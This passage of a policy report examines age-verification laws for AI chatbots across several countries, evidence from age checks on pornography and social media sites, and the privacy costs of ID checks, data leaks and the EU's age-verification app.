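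One of the listed features could make the chatbot less safe. With minors, the chatbot must not use health information from an earlier session, so it could give conflicting advice, as with the versions of Gemini for minors that had no memory. California also restricts memory but exempts information needed for the child's safety.

Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026. It requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, and Eichen and Leong expect that largely the same methods will satisfy both Colorado's law and California's.

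### The European and Chinese approaches

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission rejected self-declaration of age as a way to meet this requirement, mainly because it lacks "robustness and accuracy".

Under the guidelines, an age clause can also be a reason to check users' ages rather than a substitute for checking. If a platform's terms set a minimum age of 18 because of risks to minors, the Commission considers age verification appropriate. If they set a lower minimum for the same reason, age estimation may be enough.

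The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the act. They have limited reach over chatbots because the act defines online platforms as services that spread users' content to the public. That definition covers Instagram, including a chatbot built into it, more clearly than it covers a private conversation on ChatGPT's website.

China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI that imitates human personality and emotional interaction. Providers would have to recognise probable minors, switch them to a minors' mode and offer a way to appeal. They would also need a guardian's consent before providing emotional companionship to a minor. The final rules may differ, but the draft would legally require something like the age prediction that OpenAI uses as a matter of company policy.

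### Where the law requires a reliable check

Britain's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks on services that allow pornography or content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to Ofcom's guidance, neither self-declaration nor "general contractual restrictions" on children's use can meet that standard. The act also lets a provider conclude that children are unable to access its service only if age verification or estimation normally keeps them out, so terms that say 18+ are not enough. California's proposed rules also exclude self-declaration and contractual restrictions.

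The act covers only some chatbots. Ofcom says a chatbot is covered if users can share its output with one another, if it searches several websites or if it can generate pornography. A companion app that offers only private, non-sexual conversations can fall outside the act, even though emotional dependence is a main concern with such apps. In February 2026 the British government announced a plan to extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would not by themselves require companies to find out which users are children.

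Australia addresses companion chatbots more directly, through codes that industry groups drafted and that eSafety registered and can enforce. Services whose chatbots can produce sexual material or encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating must check users' ages before giving them access to such content. Brazil's statute bars services from relying on self-declared ages for material that minors may not legally see. It covers services that minors are likely to use, so an 18+ clause alone may not exempt a chatbot.

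The British, Australian and Brazilian rules require reliable age checks mainly for particular kinds of material. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further. In its original form, it would require every chatbot user to have an account and verify their age, freeze existing accounts until their owners did so, and ban AI companions for minors. This would end the use of chatbots without an account, which current age questions don't cover, but it would also require adults to prove their age for ordinary tasks such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

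Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced a second federal proposal, the CHATBOT Act, in April 2026. According to Ambrose, it would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications.

On 5 August 2026 a US Senate committee advanced four proposals aimed at addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The committee approved one of them, the Kids Online Safety Act, unanimously (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless". In mid-November some senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Neither the GUARD Act nor the CHATBOT Act appears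 to have become law.

### Enforcement so far

Few chatbot companies have faced penalties for failing to check ages. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, which runs an AI companion service, over whether it used age checks to keep children from pornography. In November 2025 Ofcom had fined Itai Tech £50,000 because its "nudify" site lacked such checks. Italy fined the developer of Replika much more, but under data protection law.

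In Australia, eSafety's inquiry into companion services produced changes faster than most lawsuits do, but teenagers can still look for services the regulator hasn't noticed.

American enforcement has relied mainly on older laws, such as the consumer protection statute that Florida is using against OpenAI. There is no known judgment under SB 243. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to explain, among other things, how they enforce their age restrictions. The orders were part of a study and carried no penalties.

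### The free speech question

The First Amendment is the main legal obstacle to these American laws. Courts usually apply *strict scrutiny* when a law restricts speech because of its content. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and it usually loses. *Intermediate scrutiny* is easier to satisfy, because the law must only advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

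In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The six-justice majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors have no right to this material and that the state may require proof of age to keep it from them, so the burden on adults was only incidental. The three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny because the law made it harder for adults to see speech that the Constitution protects for them.

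*Paxton* would help a state defend a law that requires an age check before a chatbot produces pornography. It gives much less support to an age check for the whole chatbot, because minors have a right to read most of what a chatbot writes, including homework help and advice about friends. New York's restrictions on flattery and on stating personal opinions also cover speech very different from the sexual material in *Paxton*, and a court could see them as restrictions on content.

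These arguments assume that a chatbot's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat the output as speech at that early stage of the case. The parties later settled, so no appeals court decided the question. Even if the output is not the company's speech, users may have their own right to receive it.

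Later rulings on age checks have mostly concerned social media and app stores. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks on social media while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. The Fifth Circuit used different reasoning in its decision on the Texas app store law, treating an app download as a commercial transaction.

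The litigation over SB 976 matters most for chatbots because Adam's Law, California's chatbot law, uses the SB 976 standard for users without an age signal. If a court blocked SB 976's age checks for social media, California would have trouble enforcing that part of Adam's Law too. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of SB 976 in force and held that it was too early to challenge the age checks because the attorney general had not yet written the rules. TikTok, Meta and Google have also challenged the law, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, supported the state in that case (EPIC, 2026). No court appears to have ruled yet on a law that requires chatbots to check ages.

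### Arguments over compulsory checks

A voluntary age check puts the company that adopts it at a disadvantage, because some adults will leave rather than take a selfie and teenagers can switch to a competitor. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, makes this argument for Singapore, which since April has required app stores to stop minors from downloading unsuitable apps. She argues that ChatGPT's teen safeguards can't reach every minor because accounts are optional and nobody checks the age entered at sign-up. She also warns that without consistent checks, users will move to the chatbots with the fewest restrictions. A compulsory rule would also remove the advantage that COPPA gives companies that avoid learning a child's age. It couldn't stop all switching, because some services operate from abroad and ignore local law.

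Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supports New York's approach of restricting specific features and holding companies accountable for them. This has an advantage over a simple age limit, because a company that removes the unsafe features for everyone doesn't need to check anyone's age.

EFF objects mainly that a law can't identify minors without also checking adults. In comments on SB 976, EFF (2025) called the law an unconstitutional restraint on the rights of "all internet users" to speak and get information. EFF also opposes the CHATBOT Act. Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that Congress would impose one set of rules for teenagers' AI use on families that may want different ones.

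Privacy groups don't all agree with EFF. EPIC supports California's proposed rules because it thinks they protect children without sacrificing users' privacy or free speech. How much users reveal depends on the type of check, since an age band from a phone discloses far less than a passport. EFF's objection is most persuasive against the GUARD Act's check on every user, and less so against a check that adults face only when they ask for sexual roleplay.

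Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objects more on policy than on constitutional grounds. She argues that legislators are copying social media measures that don't suit chatbots, and she opposes time limits, outright bans and making flattery a scapegoat. California's daily limit and New York's rule on flattery conflict with her advice. She also warns that differing state laws will complicate compliance and do little for children. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, adds that age-check mandates could disadvantage smaller companies.

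California's approach to age checks is closer to Ambrose's position than its strict reputation suggests. Its age signal, like the child flag she proposes, lets a parent set up a device once, with no document or face scan. The main difference is that her flag would be optional, while California will require every account holder to state an age.

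## What happened where age checks became compulsory

No known published study has measured what happens when a chatbot company replaces a typed birth date with a real age check. The closest evidence comes from pornography sites in the United States and Britain, and from social media in Britain and Australia. Researchers and regulators have counted closed accounts, searches and visits, and collected reports from children. One of these measures can fall without the others falling. For example, a 13-year-old who loses her YouTube account can keep watching without one, and a boy who leaves a large pornography site may move to a smaller one with worse material.

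### Pornography laws in American states

Since January 2023, Louisiana has required websites with substantial pornographic content to verify users' ages through government ID or a commercial service. Another 17 states had passed similar laws by the time *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) studied their effect on Google searches.

The researchers used a *synthetic control* to estimate what people would have searched for without the laws. They compared each state that had a law with a weighted average of states that didn't, chosen so that searches in both had followed the same course before the law. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect. They registered their plan in advance and ran the analysis in many defensible ways, which left them less room to pick a convenient result.

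Lang and colleagues found that three months after the laws passed, searches for Pornhub, the largest complying site, were 51% lower than in the comparison. Searches for the largest non-complying site were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, were 23.6% higher. Google Trends measures the relative popularity of a search term, so the 48.1% increase for a less popular site may represent fewer searches than Pornhub lost.

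Search data also don't show who was searching, so a count of searches for "VPN" can't establish whether the Phoenix Center is right that minors are especially good at using VPNs. The center, an American think tank that partly replicated the study, argues that the laws may therefore restrict adults more than they protect children.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used better data, the browsing records of individual people. By then 25 states had such laws. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on top pornography sites before access was restricted. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

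| Outcome | Hours per 100 | Share of the 50 restricted hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 | – |
| Continued on restricted sites through a VPN | 30 | 60% |
| Moved to non-complying sites | 10 | 20% |
| Stopped | 10 | 20% |

Total time fell by about 10%, because half the hours were on sites that ignored the laws and four-fifths of the rest continued in some other way.

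These figures are a poor guide to what minors did, because they cover users in general. They also mostly measure reactions to a block rather than to an age check, since Pornhub and other prominent sites responded to the laws by blocking everyone in the state. Adults willing to show a driving licence therefore needed a VPN too, and many of them would have had no reason to use one if the sites had offered a working age check. The American evidence shows less use of the complying sites and slightly less use overall, but it doesn't measure harm to children.

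### Britain since July 2025

British pornography sites had a stronger reason to comply, and most of the big ones introduced checks instead of leaving. The ten most popular sites and most of the top 100 now check ages, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counted more than 69 million completed checks across 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

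UK visits to porn sites fell sharply as soon as enforcement began on 25 July 2025. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*, citing Ofcom's data, reports that Pornhub lost about 1.5 million British viewers and that VPN use surged. This simple before-and-after comparison overstates the fall in viewing, because someone in Leeds who uses a VPN can look like a visitor from the Netherlands.

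Ofcom concluded that the checks had been an effective deterrent for children on pornography sites, according to *Online Safety*, a review of the first year by the law firm RPC. But some children were still finding pornography through search engines, on the many sites without checks. Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement pornography services report* estimates that people in Britain visit around 20,000 pornography services. That study recorded children's actual visits, which is more reliable than asking them, but it ran from October 2025 to March 2026, so it has no comparable figures from before the checks.

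Few children admit to getting round checks, and only 16% told Ofcom they thought they could. A quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the previous six months, with use most common among boys and older teenagers, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*. Some will have used one for reasons other than avoiding age checks, such as getting past a school network that blocks games.

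The results on social media are more discouraging. They are also more relevant to chatbots, because a social media service that can admit children but must protect them from harmful content resembles a chatbot with a teen mode. RPC reports that Ofcom saw no material reduction in the volume of harmful content that services were showing to children. Ofcom suggested that this might be because children were using VPNs.

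A simpler explanation is that most children had not faced a strong age check. By early 2026, 51% of 8- to 17-year-olds on popular services had been asked to prove their age, up from 41% before the duties began. Among children asked, the share who faced a method Ofcom considers highly effective rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026. If the two sets of figures describe similar children, only about 22% had faced a strong check, up from roughly 10%.

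Age prediction may also have let many children through. Ofcom believes TikTok's model may have missed a significant share of under-age users, according to Fortune (2026), and has told platforms to switch to a highly effective method. Or platforms may have identified children correctly and recommended harmful videos to them anyway. Ofcom's overall finding doesn't separate these causes, so it can't show whether better checks or better filters would help more.

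### Australia's under-16 limit

Australia went further by barring under-16s from having accounts on platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Since 10 December 2025, the platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to enforce this. Children and parents face no penalty, and the law doesn't stop children from viewing what a platform shows to people without an account.

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million under-16 accounts in Australia in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. They had blocked more than 300,000 others by March 2026 (Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*). On 6 December 2026, Meta put its own total for the first year at 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts (The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social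 media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026).

Surveys of children show a much smaller change. eSafety questioned the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the limit began and again in March and April 2026.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
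| Had their own YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had used YouTube in the past four weeks | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |

The share of children surveyed who had an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. Of the whole sample, 13% went from having an account to having none, and most of them (10% of the sample) kept using a restricted platform without one. Another 5% had an account after the limit began but not before.

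Meta's large total is barely reflected in this survey. The share of children with an Instagram account went from 21.6% to 19.3% and the share with a Facebook account from 12.4% to 11.2%, and neither change was statistically significant. Meta's total and the survey may both be right. One child can have several accounts, some of the closed ones may have been dormant, and 8.5% of the children who still had an account said they had opened a new one after a platform closed the old one. Meta's total also covers nine more months. The number of closed accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many children have left.

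Parents reported a larger fall than children did. The 37% fall in The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) is nearly twice what children reported. It appears to match an eSafety survey of 898 parents in January and February 2026. In *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?*, Howell (2026) interprets that survey as showing only modest progress. Some parents probably didn't know their children were using social media. In the later survey, a third of parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks were unaware of it, compared with 23% before the limit.

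The eSafety survey of children has no comparison group, so something other than the law could have changed the figures. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to solve this with a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares teenagers just under 16 with those just over. The law applies only to the younger group, and the two groups should otherwise be alike in most ways, so a jump in social media use at the 16th birthday would be evidence that the law had an effect.

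The researchers found no such jump among the 408 teenagers who completed both surveys. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months after the law began. The law may still have had an effect, because the researchers planned the sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use and could easily have missed a gap of 10 points. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which would fit a moderate effect. However, the law's having such an effect would not fit with the stable daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds.

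The design may also miss part of the effect on a social network. If many 15-year-olds leave Snapchat, it becomes less attractive to their 16-year-old friends, so use could fall in both age groups without a jump at the threshold.

Most children told eSafety that their wellbeing and problematic online habits had changed little or not at all, and 65.4% thought the restrictions had had no impact on them. Three months is a short time for such changes to appear, particularly since most of the children kept using the same platforms.

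### A failed law or an untested one

The Age Verification Providers Association's *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* argues that the limit has not had a fair test, because platforms barely switched the checks on. The association represents companies that sell age checks, but much of the evidence supports it. Among the children who still had an account in eSafety's survey, half said a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age. These were the most common reasons they gave, and a child could give several:

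| Reason for still having an account | Share of 357 children |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for verification | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The age check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% |
| The child used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% |

Barnes and colleagues found that the most common age check teenagers encountered was a question about their age. Many platforms relied on self-declaration even under a law with fines of up to A$49.5 million.

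But the face scans that platforms did use let through many of the under-16s who took them. In a June 2026 poll by the research company Pureprofile, only 31% of under-16s had ever taken a face scan, and close to half of those said it had judged them to be over 16 (AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026)). The children who were scanned may have looked older or been more determined than most, so the share passing might be different if everyone had to take a scan. Still, wider use of the same checks would probably have left many under-16s with accounts.

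Poor design made some checks easier to beat. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told a Senate hearing that one platform had let users try its face check an average of 24 times a day, FBC News reported. That gave a child many chances to be mistaken for someone old enough. The platform has since reversed the practice.

In a March 2026 compliance update, eSafety (2026) found that a substantial proportion of under-16s were keeping accounts, opening new ones or passing the age checks, and it focused its investigations on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* describes problems including weak barriers to opening new accounts and poor ways to report existing ones. By May, according to Inman Grant, companies had tightened their checks and made reporting easier for parents.

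To win a case, eSafety has to show that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, which is harder than showing that some children still have accounts. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October eSafety was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. GMX reports that Britain plans its own under-16 limit and intends to require "highly effective" checks instead of reasonable steps. That requirement would be a better test of the technology.

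### How far the evidence carries over to chatbots

Companies that have changed how their chatbots treat minors, such as Character.AI, have not published the data needed to show what effect the changes had. Australia's codes for chatbots took effect in March 2026, just as eSafety was collecting its three-month survey data on social media, so the survey was too early to measure the codes' effects.

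In the survey, children reported no significant change in how often they used AI chatbots after the social media limit began, although they messaged and played online games more. This is indirect evidence that not many turned to chatbots to replace lost accounts, but few children had stopped using social media, so most had little to replace.

The market for general-purpose chatbots is more concentrated than the market for pornography. According to Pew, American teenagers mainly use a few large services, so a law binding a handful of companies would cover most of their use. Suppose, for illustration, that the companies that comply account for 90% of minors' use of adult chatbots, and that a fifth of the restricted use stops, as it did on American pornography sites. Total use would then fall by 18%, compared with about 10% in the American study.

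Teenagers who want sexual roleplay can switch from one app to another, much as pornography users did. Thousands of companion apps offer it or something close to it, and many come from small developers whom regulators may never notice. Teenagers who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot may find it harder to switch, because a new one won't have their history. Some could stop, while others could try harder to keep their existing accounts.

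A pornography site that people visit without logging in has little besides their internet connection to show where they are, and a VPN can disguise that. A chatbot company often has an account with months of history, and perhaps a phone number or payment card, so it can keep applying a country's rules when the connection appears to come from abroad. This fits the Australian data, in which only 7.4% of the children who still had a social media account cited a VPN. But those children also had easier options, and more might turn to VPNs if platforms closed those off. On a chatbot that works without an account, a VPN would be as useful as it is on a pornography site.

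Some developers publish their models' weights, the files needed to run them, so anyone with a suitable computer can use the models offline, with no company to ask their age. Few ten-year-olds will set this up themselves, so the larger effect is probably indirect. A developer in another country can build a companion app on a free model at little cost, which keeps services without age checks available.

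An age check on ChatGPT doesn't stop children from using a chatbot built into a messaging app. Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, which was not among the platforms eSafety considered age-restricted, and Australian children were using messaging platforms more often after the age limit took effect than before. A law that defines chatbots by what they do, as New York's does, could cover these products, but a company would have to apply the age check to the chatbot even if the surrounding app doesn't need one.

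Parents and teachers have good reasons to help a 14-year-old get past an age check on a chatbot that explains algebra, but little reason to do so for a pornography site. YouTube is the closest parallel, because children also use it to learn and can watch without an account. The share of Australian children with their own YouTube account fell by almost ten percentage points, but the fall in the share who used it was less than half as large and not statistically significant. A compulsory check on chatbot accounts could likewise push children into logged-out use, where the company knows less about them.

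Teenagers' motive to evade a check also depends on what the check does. Australia's limit takes away their accounts, which gives them a strong motive to get them back. A chatbot check that leads to a teen mode still lets them get help with homework, so fewer will probably try to evade it, apart from those who want what it blocks. But Britain's experience with social media suggests that sorting children into a safer version may achieve little if most never face a strong check or if the safer version still shows them harmful material.

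Better evidence may come soon. New York's chatbot law and part of California's take effect on 1 January 2027, while many other states will have no such rule. Researchers could then compare chatbot use across states, as *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) did for pornography searches. To learn whether minors are safer, researchers would also need to know users' real ages and what the chatbots said to them.

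## What stronger checks cost in privacy and access

Most people who would face a stronger age check on a chatbot are adults. EFF's *Age Verification Harms Users of All Ages* (2026) argues that every method hurts users' privacy and raises the risk of identity theft. How far that holds depends on what data a check collects, which company keeps it and how soon it is deleted.

### What each check collects

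Age prediction needs no photo or document because it uses records the chatbot company already has, but it creates a new piece of personal information, an estimate of whether the user is under 18. Adults who object can email OpenAI. The surest way to stop the predictions, if their account allows it, is to verify their age by giving a selfie or an identity document to another company, Persona.

Both Yoti and Persona promise to delete what they collect. Yoti deletes selfies, document images and other personal data as soon as it has checked a Claude user's age. Anthropic receives only a pass or fail result and says it stores no personal data from the check. Persona deletes a ChatGPT user's selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI stores the date of birth or predicted age that Persona sends it, and its help page gives no deletion date for that information.

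An identity document gives the age-checking company much more information than a selfie does. Persona needs to see the user's full name, date of birth and photo, but users may cover the document number.

A date of birth also reveals more than whether someone is old enough. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together uniquely identified 87% of Americans. A later study put the figure at 63%. Someone who has mentioned their town to ChatGPT has already supplied much of the other information. OpenAI has a reason to want a minor's birth date, because it moves the account to the adult version when the user turns 18, but for a user who has already shown that they are an adult, confirmation of that would be enough.

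With an age signal, the chatbot company learns only an age band. Apple or Google holds the birth date, normally for as long as the account exists, and sometimes keeps a record of how it was confirmed. This adds little new data if the phone's owner had already given a birth date, but it leaves two companies holding the ages of most smartphone users.

### How the promises compare with recent leaks

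In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had stolen photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million such photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. At least one of these numbers is probably wrong, since both could be right only if users had sent an average of nearly 30 photos each.

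Discord blamed an outside customer service company, 5CA, which denied that anyone had hacked its systems. The photos came from people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams, and the vendor used the photos to review age appeals. The leak therefore mostly affected people disputing an age decision, such as adults Discord had mistaken for minors. A chatbot company could create the same weakness if its support staff accepted documents from users who failed the automated check. Quick deletion by Persona or Yoti would not protect a passport photo attached to a support ticket.

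Discord's later statements show how hard it is for users to know what happens to their data. In February 2026 it said that face scans never left the user's device and that its vendors deleted documents quickly, in most cases immediately. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a since-deleted help page told some British users that Persona would store their information for up to seven days. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said the company had deleted the data immediately. The statements may describe different vendors, or seven days may have been a maximum that Persona rarely used, but a user deciding whether to upload a passport could not easily have told which applied.

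That month, researchers found nearly 2,500 files of Persona's website code on a publicly accessible server. Gioino reports no leak of users' records, and Song said the code was already on every user's device in compressed form. The files attracted attention because they described 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces against watchlists and searching for news stories that link a person to terrorism or espionage. Song replied that these were options for different clients, such as employers. OpenAI's help page says only that a document is checked for the date of birth and for whether its photo matches the selfie, and users have to trust that OpenAI has not ordered any of the other checks.

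A far larger leak followed in September 2026, when a criminal marketplace offered scans of about 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. The journalist Brian Krebs traced them to IDScan, which authenticates IDs for businesses including cannabis shops, gun stores and banks. According to Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*, the company confirmed that an intruder might have copied names and licence numbers from its cloud system, but it instructed search engines not to list its notice. No chatbot company is known to have been affected.

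The scale of the IDScan leak was possible because so many scans were still there to copy. Suppose an age-checking company handles *n* checks a day and keeps each image for *k* days. An intruder who has access for *m* days can then copy about

*n*(*k* + *m*)

images. With 20,000 checks a day, a thief who copies everything at one moment gets 140,000 images if the company keeps them for a week and 7.3 million if it keeps them for a year. If the intruder stays for 30 days, the week-long policy exposes 740,000 images, and even immediate deletion exposes 600,000, because the thief can copy each image as it arrives. Persona's seven-day limit is therefore a large improvement on keeping scans indefinitely. Cutting it to zero would help less than catching intruders early.

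### Why chat histories are more sensitive

A chatbot's history can contain dated, full-sentence accounts of things the user has told nobody else, while a social media account mostly contains what its owner chose to show other people. A stolen licence scan can be used for fraud. A stolen chat history may be hard to exploit if no name is attached, but someone who also has the licence scan could blackmail the user over an affair or an illness.

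An age check adds more to this risk for some accounts than for others. A subscriber who pays by card has already given the chatbot company a name. But if someone signed up with a throwaway email address to ask about leaving a violent husband, a document check would link the account to her identity for the first time.

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit the link between a user's identity and chats by splitting the information between companies. Persona briefly has the user's name and face but not the chats, while OpenAI has the chats and perhaps a birth date. A hacker would have to break into both companies within the same few days and then match their records. Yoti deletes its data immediately, which leaves even less time.

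This division protects users better against hackers than against courts, which can give orders to both companies. Courts can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times wanted evidence for its copyright suit. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The order covered chats, not age checks, but Persona's seven-day limit is likewise a company policy that a court could suspend.

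### A proof that reveals only "over 18"

A better design would never give the chatbot company the user's name or birth date, and would not tell the age-checker which chatbot the person uses. The European Commission has built an app that aims to do this and presented it in April 2026. Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain are piloting it. According to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026), the Commission aims to make the app available throughout the EU by the end of 2026. In November the Commission published instructions for testing with the Danish and French versions.

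The European Commission's *Threat Model* describes how an age check works:

1. The user installs the app and proves their age once to an *issuer*, an organisation that a member state has approved, such as a bank or post office. They can use a national digital identity, or scan a passport or identity card and match their face to it.
2. The issuer signs a batch of proofs, usually 30, and sends them to the phone. Each states only that the holder is over 18, and the recommended maximum life is three months.
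3. When a website asks for proof of age, it sends a fresh random number that the answer must include. Nobody can then record the answer and reuse it on another visit.
4. The app shows which website is asking. The user approves with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan.
5. The phone sends the proof, and the website checks it against a public EU list of genuine issuers. It does not contact the issuer, which never learns where the person used the proof.

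Even a proof with no name on it can identify someone, because its digital signature is a unique string of characters. If an issuer secretly kept copies of the proofs it had signed for each person, a website could send the issuer a proof and ask whose it was.

A *zero-knowledge proof* prevents this by letting the phone prove to the website that it holds a valid signed proof without revealing the signature. In a simplified version, the phone locks in its hidden data, and the website then sends a random challenge. A phone with a valid signed proof can always answer correctly. If a phone without one had an even chance of passing each challenge, it would pass 20 in a row with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. In practice, the phone generates the challenges itself using a mathematical function whose output it can't predict or control, so it needs to send only one message.

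Phones that can't produce a zero-knowledge proof send one of the 30 signed proofs and then delete it. No two websites see the same signature, so they can't use it to recognise the same visitor. But the proof reveals which issuer signed it, and therefore usually the person's country. A dishonest issuer that had kept copies could also still identify the person.

In the published design, the website never contacts the issuer, so the issuer could track uses of a credential only with the fallback, and only if the two worked together. EFF's claim, in a post on zero-knowledge proofs, that issuers could track every use is therefore too broad. EFF's warning about concentrated power is stronger. Users have to renew their proofs at least every three months, so an issuer that refused someone could cut them off from every service that accepted nothing else.

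Yoti's identity app, which Claude already accepts, is a simpler option of this kind, but the user has to trust Yoti as both the issuer and the maker of the app.

### Remaining weaknesses of the EU app

Within hours of the EU age verification app's launch, the security researcher Paul Moore showed how to bypass it in less than two minutes. heise online's *EU age verification app* reports that the app left sensitive data unprotected on the phone. EFF describes a browser extension that made the system accept the same "over 18" token repeatedly. According to TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*, Moore's main complaint was that the app would not keep minors out, and he did not dispute its privacy design.

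The privacy design, however, was not fully in use. *EU Age Control* (Bednar, 2026) describes a gap between the cryptography that officials advertised and what the app contained. EFF similarly found zero-knowledge proofs switched on only in a demonstration version. In August 2026 the European Commission made these proofs mandatory in its specification, except where a device has to use the fallback (*EU Age Verification Blueprint*). Users will be protected only if each country builds its app to that specification. The Commission describes its own code as a reference version that is not ready for public use.

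Other weaknesses come from the design. An adult sitting next to a minor, such as an older brother, can approve a check for them. The app tries to confirm that the phone and the browser are close together, but this should stop only strangers who try to approve a check remotely. An adult can also set up the app on a child's phone. The child then has up to 30 proofs and her own PIN, and the app cannot detect that she is not the person who enrolled.

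A website could catch a child using an adult's proof of age by scanning the user's face at every check, but the Commission rejected this as a disproportionate invasion of privacy. It rates the remaining risk as medium and relies on the three-month limit and on restrictions on how many batches of proofs one adult can get. These measures should make it hard to run a business selling proofs to teenagers, but they would hardly inconvenience a parent who wants to help one child.

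Theft of an issuer's signing key would be rarer but would affect many more people. A thief could produce unlimited proofs that looked genuine until the Commission removed the issuer from its list. The basic design has no way to cancel a single proof.

The app would suit a chatbot with accounts better than one without. A logged-in user needs to prove their age only once, while someone who opens ChatGPT without an account might need a new proof on every visit. On a phone that relies on the fallback, 30 visits would then use up the batch of proofs.

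Europeans may still have to show a passport to a chatbot's age-checking company because, as Bednar points out, platforms don't have to use the privacy-preserving app. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a Kids Act that would bar under-13s from social media and require parental supervision until 15. Burt (2026) reports in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* that the act would also extend age checks to AI services. The member states and the European Parliament have yet to approve it. The app could prove ages other than 18, but many 13-year-olds would first need a document to enrol with.

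### Adults who cannot pass

Some adults have no suitable ID. *Who Lacks ID in America Today?* (2024), a University of Maryland study, estimated that about 21 million adult citizens, or just under 9%, had no current driving licence, and about 2.6 million, or 1%, had no government photo ID. Black and Hispanic Americans were less likely than white Americans to have a current licence. In a 2021 survey for the British government, 4% of eligible voters had no photo ID in which they were still recognisable, and 9% had none that was both recognisable and in date. The higher British figure is more relevant to ChatGPT because Persona rejects expired documents.

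A face check helps many of these people, but young adults often fail it, and its errors vary by sex and ancestry. Age prediction may err in different ways, such as mistaking an adult studying for school exams for a 16-year-old because they ask much the same questions. No chatbot company is known to have published figures on false blocks by age, race or disability.

Stronger checks might leave some adults with no way to prove their age. In the earlier example of a million accounts, age prediction wrongly flagged 45,000 adults. If a fifth of them fail the face check and 1% to 9% of those have no acceptable document, a rough estimate is that 90 to 810 adults would be in that position. If the law required a check on all 900,000 adults, as the original GUARD Act would, the number would be 20 times as high, or 1,800 to 16,200. These shares are small, but on a service with a billion users, checking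 every adult would leave 1.8 million to 16.2 million people unable to prove their age.

On ChatGPT these adults would stay in teen mode, which at least has no advertising, but on Claude they would lose their accounts.

### Anonymous use

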